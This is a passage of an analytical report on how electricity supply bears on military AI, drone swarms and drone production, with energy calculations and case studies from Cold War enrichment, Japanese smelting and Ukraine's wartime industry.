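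The centrifuge let the Soviet Union, which had much less electricity than the United States, expand its enrichment several times over while using less power than before, but this does not mean that it won the arms race. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, used plutonium, and until 1964 almost all of the country's enriched uranium came from diffusion plants. By 1963 these plants had a capacity of at least 4.4 million units a year, about a quarter of what the American plants would have when complete. They would have used about 3% of Soviet electricity. The Soviet Union made more weapons-grade uranium than the United States partly because it kept making it for 24 years after the United States had stopped.

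The United States could afford to stay with diffusion, but it became expensive. In the 1982 financial year, electricity cost $802 million, 45% of the enrichment programme's operating budget, according to GAO, the American government's audit office. Electricity's share at an AI data centre is far smaller, at about 7%. Bukharin estimated that by the early 2000s production cost perhaps $20 per unit in Russia and about $70 in the United States, although Russia also had cheap labour and materials. France has since replaced its diffusion plant with centrifuges, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and the last American diffusion plant closed in 2013.

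### Japan's aluminium smelters

Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and more than doubled again in 1979 and 1980. Japan was then one of the world's largest aluminium producers. It made about 1.2 million tonnes in 1977, and its smelters got most of their electricity from oil-fired power stations.

A smelter of that period used about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of metal, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour added $150 to the cost of a tonne. A rise of five cents added $750, about half the price of a tonne at the time. Smelters in countries with cheap hydropower had no such increase, so Japanese smelters could not compete.

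By 1987 Japan was making only about 40,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. The last smelter, at Kambara, had its own hydroelectric stations and survived until 2014. When the smelters closed, shareholders lost their investment and workers lost their jobs. But companies that made cars, cans and window frames imported aluminium, and Japan used more of it in 1990 than before the closures. Japanese companies also invested in smelters near large rivers in Indonesia and Brazil, in return for part of the output.

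Japan could manage the loss of almost all its domestic smelting in 1987 because its trade routes were open. During the war its smelters had depended on imported bauxite, and when the blockade stopped the supply, aluminium production fell to 9% of its 1944 peak by July 1945. This was a serious threat because the aircraft factories were left relying on stocks of metal, which the United States Strategic Bombing Survey thought would have run out if the factories had been producing any faster.

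### Which shortages decide

An energy shortage is most dangerous when it comes suddenly, affects an energy source that has no substitute, and outlasts stocks. German aviation fuel in 1944 is the clearest example. Fighters could not fly on coal or wood, stocks were small, and new plants took years to build. Japan had more warning in 1941, but its oil stocks would last one or two years, while Germany had needed 18 years to go from the first laboratory success to 14 synthetic fuel plants.

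Shortages matter less when a country has time to change its methods or can buy what it lacks. The Soviet Union had decades to replace its diffusion plants. Japan could import aluminium in the 1980s, and Taiwan replaced its lost Qatari gas in 2026, though both had to pay for the replacements.

Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and they suggest another explanation. Both damaging shortages hit countries at war with stronger enemies, so the deciding factor may be whether an enemy is attacking the supply. That seems to be only part of the answer, because Germany kept its forces supplied until 1944 despite an Allied blockade that began in 1939. It had coal, Romanian oil and civilians whose fuel it could take.

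AI companies waiting for a grid connection are more like Japan's aluminium users in the 1980s than the German air force. They usually know about the delay in advance, and they can generate their own power, rent computing capacity abroad or buy chips that do more work per watt. That last option is harder for China, which has more electricity than the United States but less efficient chips. In the Cold War, too, the country with less electricity had the more efficient machines. An attack that suddenly cut the power to a military data centre would be closer to the events of May 1944, unless its operators had backup power or could move the work elsewhere.

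## What does a drone swarm need electricity for?

A drone swarm needs electricity to train its software, to fly, and to run its processors and radios. Each of these uses takes little electricity compared with what a frontier AI company needs. The batteries of 10,000 small drones hold about 2 megawatt-hours, which a 1 GW data centre uses in about seven seconds. Military units can charge the batteries from generators, so a country's total electricity supply has little effect on how many drones it can fly. So far, slow purchasing and immature software have held swarms back more than a lack of electricity has.

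### The American programmes

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years to counter China. T. S. Allen, an army officer who directed the programme until mid-2025, says in the Brookings panel discussion *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that it had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left and had ordered thousands more. He considers this a success but thinks ground forces probably need about ten times what Replicator delivered.

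Aditi Kumar, who helped lead the Pentagon office behind Replicator, says on the same panel that the programme's founders saw military culture as the main obstacle, ahead of money and legal authority. She adds that thousands of aircraft are not much help to a commander who cannot coordinate them. Replicator therefore spent a lot on software and on libraries of data to train it.

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Defense One (2026). DAWG tests drones and coordination software with the companies that make them, and the armed services will run many of the resulting programmes. DAWG's budget for the 2026 financial year was $225.9 million. The Trump administration requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment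 in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

Most of that money is not for swarms. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request, which he put at $53.6 billion, covers all of the department's work on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, and $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", or supplying forces under attack. Collaborative autonomy, the item closest to swarming, would get $4.5 billion, or 8% of the request.

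Congress had not settled the request by late November. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wanted roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. But the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the administration's $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senators proposed moving some of the money into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, puts the amount at nearly $69 billion across all defence programmes and lists drones among the priorities of the senators' bill.

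The Pentagon is also reorganising. In July Hegseth created a drone office with powers taken from the armed services, according to Scanlon's *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the command's start date, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), but creating such a command requires legislation. At a Senate hearing in May, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, agreed that the rules for autonomous weapons had to be updated, as The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports.

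Two projects deal with coordination more directly. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes Swarm Forge, a flagship project for autonomous drone swarms. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is a competition to develop software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon said in November that this work had advanced but that it would publish results only at the end, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

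The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years. After its second competition, in September, it planned to buy about 60,000 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). These purchases do not by themselves create a swarm, because each drone may still need its own pilot.

### Which swarms have been shown to work?

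Experts told The Cipher Brief in late 2025 that the drones in a true swarm act autonomously and respond to one another. Many systems that companies and armies call swarms have not yet met this standard in public, at least not at the size their developers intend.

| System | Aim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer software, Ukraine | Attacks by coordinated groups | 3–8 drones at a time, in over 100 combat uses |
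| Saab swarm, Sweden | Soldiers control 100 drones at once | 10 quadcopters in a demonstration video |
| Autonomous Collaborative Teaming, US | Hundreds or thousands of vehicles | Contracts for prototype software |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, US | One operator directs a mixed fleet | Competition results not yet published |
| Atlas, China | Strikes by a mass of coordinated drones | A military demonstration in 2026 |

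Ukraine's figures come from a Wall Street Journal report and are the strongest evidence in the table, because the drones faced a real enemy. They also show how small working swarms were in 2025. Ukraine's "Spider Web" attack on Russian air bases that June used more than 100 drones, but people still did much of the directing. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video in which the ten Swedish quadcopters sent back pictures from above a snowy forest, which is much easier than attacking a defended target.

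Atlas is harder to judge because Krejsa and Benich do not say how many drones flew or whether anyone tried to jam them. They describe it as a mass of coordinated strike drones, each "little more than a smartphone with propellers" in industrial terms.

Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a true swarm existed but had not yet come together. The main difficulty is getting the drones to adapt when the target moves or the defenders do something unexpected. Retired Rear Admiral Mike Studeman thought true swarms were "probably a bridge too far today" for complex operations. Both men were describing a problem of software and testing, though their opinions are a year old and the software may have improved a good deal since.

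### Training the software

A drone that finds its own targets needs a vision model to recognise objects in its camera's pictures. YOLOv5, an open family of such models, is small enough to run on a drone. Its developer, Ultralytics, says that training takes two days for the small version and eight days for the largest on a single V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. The V100 draws up to 300 watts. If the rest of the computer and its cooling use as much again, the total is 0.6 kilowatts:

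> small version = 0.6 kW × 48 hours ≈ 29 kWh
>
> largest version = 0.6 kW × 192 hours ≈ 115 kWh

Training Grok 4 took roughly 310 million kWh, about 11 million times as much as training the small vision model and 2.7 million times as much as training the largest. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the electricity to train the small model costs about $2.40.

Armies have to retrain these models often, as the enemy changes its camouflage and equipment. Allen says that Ukrainian forces update their drone software within days or weeks. Even training 100 copies of the largest model every week for a year would use only about 600,000 kWh, or 0.2% of the electricity for Grok 4. Developers can also start from models that are already trained. Krejsa and Benich note that Ukrainians use open-source AI tools that are free to download and adapt.

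Coordination software may need more computing, because developers test it by flying thousands of simulated drones through many versions of a battle. Suppose a programme ran 1,000 H100 chips on simulations for a month, at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip of xAI's Memphis site:

> 1,000 chips × 1.5 kW × 720 hours ≈ 1.1 million kWh

This would still be less than 0.4% of the electricity for Grok 4. The simulations would draw 1.5 megawatts, a fraction of what even a traditional data centre uses. Some ways of coordinating drones need much less electricity. Hungarian researchers have designed a 100-drone swarm that has no central controller and follows rules based on how animals flock. A small processor can run these rules because each drone mainly has to respond to its neighbours.

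Collecting useful data is probably a bigger obstacle than powering the computers, and more electricity doesn't make it easier. A vision model needs pictures of the right vehicles in the right weather, and a simulation needs to match what happens when radios fail and drones get shot down.

### How much endurance does onboard AI cost?

A battery-powered drone has to share its battery between its motors and its electronics:

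> endurance = battery energy ÷ (flight power + processor power)

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have flown DJI's Mavic 3, a Chinese consumer drone. According to DJI's specifications, it has a 77 watt-hour battery, weighs 895 grams and can hover for up to 40 minutes.

> power while hovering = 77 watt-hours ÷ (40 ÷ 60) hours ≈ 115 watts

Most of a drone's electricity goes to its motors, and the rest powers its camera, radio and other electronics. Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, small AI computers for robots and drones, draw 7 to 60 watts depending on the model and workload.

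The extra computer also adds weight. In theory, the power a drone needs to hover is proportional to its weight raised to the exponent 1.5. An extra 100 grams for a circuit board and cooling would raise the Mavic's weight by 11% and its hovering power by 17%, or about 20 watts.

| Extra processor power | Hovering time, ignoring the added weight | Hovering time with 100 g added |
|---|---|---|
| 7 watts | 38 minutes | 32 minutes |
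| 15 watts | 35 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 25 watts | 33 minutes | 29 minutes |

A 15-watt processor therefore shortens the original 40-minute flight by about nine minutes, and more than half of that loss comes from the processor's weight. Designers can avoid much of that weight by building the processor into the aircraft from the start, in place of other electronics.

Larger drones lose a smaller share of their flight time to onboard computing. DJI's Matrice 350 carries two batteries that together hold 526 watt-hours and can fly for up to 55 minutes, so it uses about 575 watts. Adding 60 watts of computing, the most a Jetson Orin draws, would reduce the flight to about 50 minutes if the weight stayed the same.

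Attack drones lose even less to onboard computing. A drone that empties a 0.2 kWh battery in 20 minutes uses an average of 600 watts. Running a 15-watt processor throughout would shorten its flight by half a minute. If the drone needed AI only to guide itself through the last two minutes, after jamming had cut off its pilot, the processor would use half a watt-hour, or 0.25% of the battery.

A processor shortens a fixed-wing drone's flight by a larger share than a rotor drone's, because wings need less power than rotors to keep the same weight in the air. If an aircraft with the Mavic's battery could cruise on 50 watts, it would fly for 92 minutes. A 15-watt processor would reduce that to 71 minutes, a loss of 23% even without counting the processor's weight.

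Krejsa and Benich argue that greater autonomy requires more electricity storage on board, "whether for rotors or for reasoning". These figures support this, but also show that rotors usually need far more electricity than reasoning does. A chip that does the same work with less power saves electricity and needs less cooling equipment.

### Does jamming drain a drone's battery?

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues in Small Wars Journal's *The Power Trap* (2026) that the American military has neglected the power its AI needs in the field. He divides military AI into three classes according to how much power it uses and how much it depends on communications:

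- **Pre-computed systems**, such as swarm coordination tools, do most of their work before a mission. They need little power on board, and the amount is predictable.
- **Edge-dominant systems**, such as a camera that recognises targets with an onboard processor, need steady but limited power and only a modest link.
- **Reachback-dependent systems** send data to distant computers and wait for the results. They include language models that help commanders make decisions. They need a fast, constant link and can fail quickly without it.

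Mako thinks that systems which switch between onboard and remote computing are the most vulnerable. He says that when jamming cuts the link, the vehicle has to run the computing on its own chips, which were not designed for constant AI work, and this drains its battery. He reports that in recent American exercises in the Pacific, drones that "once loitered for hours" ran out of power quickly after losing their links, but he gives no figures for power or flight time and does not name the exercises.

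Extra computing does shorten a drone's flight, but processors alone are unlikely to halve the endurance of most flying drones. To do so, they would have to use as much power as everything else on board combined. For the Mavic, that would be about 115 watts, almost twice the maximum for a Jetson Orin. An extra 25 watts would shorten its hovering time by 18%. The net loss would be smaller if the drone also stopped transmitting video when the link failed.

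Jamming can shorten flights in other ways. A drone may circle while searching for a signal or take a longer route home, and its radio may transmit at higher power to get through. Observers at an exercise could easily attribute the whole loss to AI unless they measured the power used by the motors, radio and processor separately. Mako recommends that the Pentagon approve AI systems only after they have worked acceptably without communications or outside power. Such tests could supply the missing measurements.

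His claim is more convincing for vehicles that use little power to move. A drifting uncrewed boat with a 1 kWh battery could keep watch for 200 hours if its sensors and radio used 5 watts. If it lost its link and had to run a 25-watt processor all the time as well, the battery would last 33 hours. Command posts could have a similar problem, because they may run several powerful computers from batteries or a small generator.

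Satellite links also use power. SpaceX's Starlink Mini terminal typically draws 25 to 40 watts and weighs more than a kilogram, heavier than a Mavic 3 drone. A small drone that needs a satellite link would normally have to connect by radio to a larger vehicle or ground station with a terminal. According to Mako, terminals that can use satellites in several different orbits are harder to cut off but often need even more power.

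A swarm's coordination software is the kind that Mako says needs little power. But Bendett points out that the drones need secure communications to share their condition, route and any changes in the target. Jamming would therefore probably stop them from coordinating long before their batteries ran out.

### Charging 10,000 drones

The batteries of a very large swarm hold little energy by the standards of a data centre:

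> 10,000 batteries × 0.2 kWh = 2,000 kWh = 2 megawatt-hours
>
> 2 megawatt-hours ÷ 1,000 megawatts = 0.002 hours ≈ 7 seconds

If chargers lose 15% of the electricity they draw, charging all the batteries takes about 2.35 megawatt-hours, which is still less than nine seconds of the data centre's supply. If an army used 10,000 drones every day for a year, charging them would take about 860 megawatt-hours, which the data centre would use in 52 minutes. That would be 3.65 million drones, in line with Hegseth's expectation that the Pentagon will have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years.

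Charging speed is a more practical limit than the amount of electricity. To charge all 10,000 batteries in one hour, a unit would need 2.35 megawatts, or about 40 generators of 60 kilowatts each. Charging them over ten hours would take only four generators. The unit would also need thousands of chargers, or fewer chargers and people to keep swapping the batteries. It would need a safe place to charge them too, because a row of running generators is noisy and hot.

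Fuel would not be much of a problem at this scale. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.3 kWh per litre, so charging every battery once would take about 700 litres. An American Abrams tank carries more than twice that much fuel. One of the US Army's standard fuel trucks, which holds about 9,500 litres, could carry enough to charge every battery 13 times.

One-way drones can avoid almost all field charging, because each needs only one full charge, which a depot can give it before the mission. A charged lithium battery loses only a few per cent of its charge a month in storage, although keeping it full for long periods shortens its life. Drones that return need more charging in the field, because they may fly several times a day.

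### Power in the field

Small military drones mostly run on batteries, while larger ones often burn fuel. One example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that runs on jet fuel (Andar, Krishnaiah and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging Energy Technology and the Future Fight in the Indo-Pacific*). Such an aircraft generates its own electricity in flight, so a processor adds little to its fuel consumption. Its range depends on fuel deliveries rather than chargers.

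Units that charge electric drones from generators also depend on fuel. Fuel convoys are vulnerable to attack, which is one reason the Pentagon is interested in batteries and solar panels. It is also looking for ways to deliver fuel without drivers, and in November it awarded a $5.9 million contract for uncrewed boats and ground vehicles that carry extra fuel tanks, according to a company press release in Seapower Magazine, *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026). The DAWG request includes three times as much for contested logistics as for collaborative autonomy, though the logistics money would also pay for moving other supplies.

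Mako says that in the war in Ukraine, generators, solar panels and small local grids have repeatedly struggled to keep AI systems running near the front. Again he gives no figures. Such a shortage could happen even in a country with plenty of electricity, because a unit with no working power line can't use a power station hundreds of kilometres away. Building another power station would not help the unit get more generators, fuel or batteries.

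Defending against a swarm may strain field power supplies more than flying one. High-power microwave weapons can disable many drones at once, but Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at CNAS, told The Cipher Brief that they need a lot of energy and have a short range. Lasers also need a lot of power while firing. If a 50-kilowatt laser turned 30% of its electricity into light, it would draw 167 kilowatts, nearly as much as three of the 60-kilowatt generators can supply. A five-second shot would use only about 0.23 kWh, slightly more than one drone's battery holds.

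The national grid matters more at permanent bases, where forces train, store drones and charge them before sending them out. American bases rely almost entirely on the public grid, according to Andar and colleagues, and most lack a microgrid, a local network that can keep running when the public one fails. Bases can protect drone charging with fairly modest equipment. Fort Carson in Colorado has a battery that stores 8.5 megawatt-hours and can deliver 4.25 megawatts. If it were full and powered nothing else, it could charge 10,000 drone batteries more than three times during a blackout.

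## Would a power shortfall slow the making of drones?

A national power shortage would probably do little to slow the assembly of small drones. Making a million of them takes roughly 0.4 TWh of energy, including mining and refining the materials. A 1 GW data centre uses that much electricity in three weeks. Ukraine expects to build about 7 million drones in 2026 even though Russia is bombing its power stations. But Ukraine imports the battery cells and magnets, so its record is weaker evidence about a country that wants to make every part at home.

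### The energy in a drone's parts

The Kolibri 10, an attack drone from the Ukrainian company TAF Industries, is a useful example because its battery specification is public. According to *Powering the Modern Battlefield* (2026), a report by the battery research firm Benchmark, its battery pack has 24 lithium-ion cells and stores 0.444 kWh. Benchmark estimates that the drone's four motors contain about 56 rare-earth magnets.

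To make battery cells, a factory coats metal foil with a paste, dries it in ovens, assembles the cells in rooms with very dry air, and then charges them for the first time. Degen, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Energy consumption of current and future production of lithium-ion and post lithium-ion*, find that the dry rooms use the most energy. They calculate that a factory needs between 20 and 37.5 kWh for each kWh of battery capacity. *Energy use for GWh-scale lithium-ion battery production* (2020) gives a higher figure of 50 to 65 kWh, based on public data from two large factories. Taking the highest of these:

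> factory electricity for a million packs = 1,000,000 × 0.444 kWh × 65 ≈ 29 million kWh

A 1 GW data centre uses that in a day and a half. The materials take far more. Degen (2024), in *Comparative life cycle assessment of lithium-ion, sodium-ion, and solid-state*, includes them and arrives at 296 to 624 kWh of primary energy per kWh of capacity. (Primary energy counts the fuel that power stations burn, so it overstates the electricity.)

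CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* gives the energy needed per kilogram of the other main materials. The weights in this table are rough assumptions for a drone the size of the Kolibri, and the battery figure is the highest that Degen gives.

| Part | Energy intensity | Amount per drone | Energy per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cells | 624 kWh per kWh | 0.444 kWh | 277 kWh |
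| Electronics | 208 kWh per kg | 0.3 kg | 62 kWh |
| Carbon-fibre frame | 79 kWh per kg | 0.5 kg | 40 kWh |
| Motors, counted as aluminium | 43 kWh per kg | 0.5 kg | 22 kWh |
| Total | | | about 400 kWh |

Magnets may take much more energy per kilogram to make than aluminium, but a drone contains only a small amount of them. If a drone's magnets weighed 60 grams and needed ten times as much energy per kilogram as aluminium, they would add about 26 kWh to the energy used to make the drone.

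At 400 kWh each, a million drones would take 0.4 TWh to make, or 0.009% of the electricity the United States generated in 2025. Final assembly, in which workers cut frames, solder circuit boards and test the finished aircraft, might take only 5 kWh per drone, including light and heat.

A plant that assembled a million drones a year would draw about 0.6 megawatts on average, and a factory that made their battery cells would draw a little over 3 megawatts. Both are well below the 10 to 25 megawatts of a traditional data centre, so drone makers should find it much easier than AI companies to get a grid connection. But a cell factory needs steady power, because an outage would let moisture into the dry rooms.

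### Ukraine's drone output during the blackouts

Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of whether a power shortage slows drone production. Most of the output figures below come from the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a study done with Ukraine's defence industry association. The 2024 and 2026 figures come from Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

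| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | Russia begins attacking power lines and substations |
| 2023 | More than Ukraine imported | Attacks on lines and substations continue |
| 2024 | About 2 million | Strikes damage or destroy up to 9 GW of power stations; rolling blackouts |
| 2025 | Up to 200,000 small attack drones a month | Blackouts of up to 12 hours a day in some regions |
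| 2026 | About 7 million expected | Attacks and repairs continue |

Counts of Ukraine's drone production vary widely, but all show enormous growth. Meduza gives only a few hundred drones for 2022, while President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was already making 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's purchasing agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it covers only one buyer.

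Estimates of the damage to the power system differ too. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war* (2025) puts the 9 GW at about 15% of Ukraine's pre-war capacity. Michigan Public's *Russia targets Ukraine's energy grid as winter sets in* (2024) reported that the year's strikes had knocked out more than half of Ukraine's capacity. The higher figure may include plants that engineers soon repaired, or leave out plants that Russia had already occupied. The Kyiv Independent reported the 12-hour blackouts. Culverwell's *Reporter's notebook* (2026) describes workers at one thermal power plant still stopping their repairs to run for the shelters in November 2026.

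The same shortage badly hurt Ukraine's heavy industry. Ferrexpo, the country's largest maker of iron ore pellets, produced 47% fewer pellets in 2025 because its plants lacked power, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s smart power attacks are crippling Ukraine’s economy* (2026). The steelmaker ArcelorMittal lost more than a quarter of its finished rolled products to power shortages in a single January, according to The Financial Express' *Power drought tips Ukraine's economy into worst crisis since war's first year*. The newspaper also cites a business survey in which half of the companies had reduced output.

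Drone workshops could cope with a shortfall more easily because they need little power. At 5 kWh per drone, assembling 7 million a year takes an average of 4 megawatts. Ukraine commissioned more than 1,000 megawatts of small, scattered power plants in 2025, according to its Energy Ministry. A workshop can also run on a diesel generator, as most Ukrainian businesses now do at times. Assembling a drone entirely on generator power would take about 1.5 litres of diesel, which costs far less than the $90 to $130 that the Snake Island Institute gives for a battery pack.

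The industry is also spread out. The institute counts 7 Ukrainian drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2024, and TAF alone has over 20 production sites. A local blackout or a missile strike therefore stops only part of the country's output. Drone makers may get priority when electricity is short, but there is little evidence for this. In September 2026 the prime minister said that more critical facilities had backup power, but did not say whether these included drone factories (Nowakowsky, 2026, *Ukraine enters winter better prepared than last year, PM says*).

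Imports helped most. Ukraine imported nearly 56 million lithium-ion cells and packs in 2024, up from 6 million in 2021, though many probably went into power banks and backup systems. Ukrainian workshops join the cells into packs, but the energy used to make the cells came from other countries' grids.

The blackouts therefore tested mainly the assembly stage, which takes about 5 of the 400 kWh needed to make each drone. They show that a country can assemble drones with a badly damaged grid, but not that it could make cells, magnets and circuit boards under the same conditions. Ferrexpo's losses suggest that heavier industries would struggle.

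The power cuts may have slowed drone production even though output rose. Orders and funding grew so quickly that production could have multiplied even if every workshop had lost a tenth of its working hours. A drone commander said in January 2026 that production of long-range drones was growing with no supply problems, according to Euromaidan Press' *95% made in Ukraine*. But commanders have good reason not to disclose shortages.

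The Snake Island Institute asked 30 Ukrainian manufacturers about their logistical and production problems. The most common were expensive components (37%), disrupted deliveries (33%), customs delays (30%) and unreliable suppliers (30%). Power cuts are not among the listed answers, though some of the 27% who answered "other" could have meant them. The survey took place before the winter of 2025–26, when the power shortage was severe.

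### Do American arms plants compete with data centres?

Bazilian and Matisek argue that data centres in Virginia and Arizona compete directly for power with the factories that build American weapons. They say an ammunition plant in a region short of power cannot increase production quickly, whatever the military need. As evidence, they cite the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces used up munitions in five weeks that may take up to five years to replace. They attribute this delay partly to "energy-bound production lines".

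They don't say how much energy it takes to make a missile, but even a generous estimate is small. If a 1.5-tonne interceptor were made entirely of electronics, the most energy-intensive material on CSIS's list, making it would take about 310,000 kWh. Making a thousand would take 0.31 TWh, which a 1 GW data centre uses in 16 days. The five-year delay could have many other causes, such as too few orders before the war, specialised parts or a lack of trained workers.

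CSIS estimates the energy needed for American weapons production in a long war with a major power in the Indo-Pacific. It breaks down aircraft, ships, munitions and uncrewed vehicles into materials and multiplies the weight of each material by the energy needed to make it. The total is 17.4 petajoules a year, five times the energy needed at roughly current production rates.

> 17.4 petajoules ÷ 3.6 petajoules per TWh ≈ 4.8 TWh

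That is about two-thirds of the electricity a 1 GW data centre uses in a year, and the estimate includes gas and coal as well as electricity. CSIS acknowledges that the estimate is too low, because it covers only some weapons and leaves out final assembly. But even ten times as much energy, all of it electric, would be about 1% of American electricity generation. Several experts told CSIS that military budgets would limit production long before energy did.

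Uncrewed vehicles account for much of the extra energy in the war scenario. A planned type of uncrewed surface ship makes up nearly half of the combined increase in electronics and aluminium between CSIS's middle scenario and the war scenario. Small flying drones aren't the main reason for the extra energy, and a swarm of quadcopters would need far less metal than a swarm of these ships.

CSIS does find a risk in particular regions. The area served by the grid operator PJM has 55% of American titanium capacity, 50% of aluminium capacity and 31% of steel capacity. Developers also plan 48.5 GW of data centres there, equal to 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. CSIS concludes that the country has enough energy for wartime production but may be unable to deliver it quickly to the right places. The American Gas Foundation supported the research, and CSIS's recommendations include more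 pipelines.

Like Bazilian and Matisek, CSIS names no arms plant that cut output because a data centre had taken its power. Its closest examples have other causes. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, Samsung, NXP and Infineon were asked to shut their chip factories so that homes could have electricity. They had to scrap hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of unfinished chips. In 2022 Century Aluminum idled its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, after its power costs tripled.

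These examples still show which suppliers are exposed to power problems. A chip factory can lose weeks of work in a short blackout, and a smelter can become unprofitable when electricity prices rise. A drone assembly plant is much less at risk from blackouts or price rises, but it depends on both kinds of supplier for parts.

Data centres may affect arms suppliers more through prices than through blackouts. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) cites a calculation by PJM's independent market monitor that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of one recent capacity auction. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centres that were not yet running. The calculation largely holds the supply of power plants constant, so it probably overstates what consumers would have saved over a longer period without data centres.

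Some civilian manufacturers are already worried about the price of electricity. Charlotte Pipe, a plumbing manufacturer in North Carolina, has a plastics plant that needs 13 megawatts and a foundry that needs nearly six times as much. Its government affairs manager said the company does not oppose data centres but does not want to pay for them, according to CUNY's *As data centers reshape US energy markets* (2026).

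New factories have a stronger case for government help than existing ones. A plant that adds a night shift may be able to use its existing grid connection, while a new smelter or titanium works could wait as long as a data centre to be connected. A legal designation for critical electrical infrastructure now applies mostly to military bases, and CSIS wants the government to extend it to the most important industrial sites. Bazilian and Matisek propose "Defense Energy Security Zones", where energy projects would get faster federal permits. In April 2026 President Trump declared grid equipment and large energy projects essential to national defence, which allows the government to support them under the Defense Production Act.

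### Parts, money and workers

Countries with more electricity don't necessarily make more drones. The United States has far more electricity than Ukraine, but Benchmark estimates that it makes about 100,000 drones a year, fewer than Ukraine makes in a week. Russia has a much larger and less damaged power system than Ukraine, yet it reportedly aims to build 7.3 million small attack drones in 2026, which is close to Ukraine's total. The Russian figure is a Ukrainian intelligence estimate and may be too high.

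Access to Chinese parts is a more serious limit for Ukraine. Of the 30 manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed, 29 imported components from China and 12 reported delays there. China has tightened its export rules for drone parts several times since 2023, and some Ukrainian manufacturers have seen prices triple. Chinese suppliers' share of Ukraine's drone component imports, by value, fell from almost 90% in early 2024 to 38% in the first half of 2025. But the real decline is probably smaller, because some Chinese parts now arrive through intermediaries in countries such as Poland.

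Magnets are the hardest part to replace. Drone motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, which produce a lot of turning force for their weight. China makes more than 80% of these magnets. At 56 per drone, 7 million drones for Ukraine would need about 390 million magnets. If each weighed a gram, that would be 390 tonnes, or 0.13% of the 300,000 tonnes that China made in 2024. China could still stop even this small supply by refusing export licences.

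Making motors in Ukraine solves only part of the problem. The Ukrainian company Motor-G opened a factory in late 2024 and was approaching 100,000 motors a month by autumn 2025. That is enough for about 25,000 four-motor drones a month, while Ukraine's defence minister wanted 400,000. Motor-G also imports its magnets, copper wire and winding machines, mostly from China. TAF's founder said he was negotiating to buy a Chinese factory's entire motor output when Russian buyers bought the factory.

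The United States has already had a similar shortage. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, over U.S. military aid to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone. Making the cells for those batteries takes very little electricity, but Skydio still could not quickly find another supplier.

American rules also restrict the supply of parts. From October 2027 the Pentagon can no longer buy batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, and wider restrictions on Chinese battery technology follow between 2028 and 2031. An executive order of July 2026 makes exemptions harder to get. These rules should reduce the risk of another case like Skydio's, but they could slow production if other suppliers can't expand in time. The European Union has put speed first by letting Ukraine use its EU loan to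 buy drones with a large share of foreign parts.

Orders and money also matter. TAF says it could raise output from 80,000 drones a month to 150,000 if it had the funding. TAF sells drones, so it would be expected to say this, but deliveries from Ukrainian manufacturers as a whole have risen as orders have grown. Ukraine's defence ministry contracted for 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, and deliveries more than tripled.

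Ukrainian companies now face problems that money alone may not solve. Meduza reports that many skilled workers have left the country or are fighting at the front. Manufacturers also struggle to find buildings, because owners fear that a drone factory will attract Russian missiles. Swarmer, which makes the coordination software that Ukraine has used in combat, is now based in Texas, and other firms are opening factories in Germany and the United Kingdom. Meduza does not list power cuts among the industry's problems, although they may be one reason manufacturing in Ukraine has become harder.

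### The shared battery and motor industry

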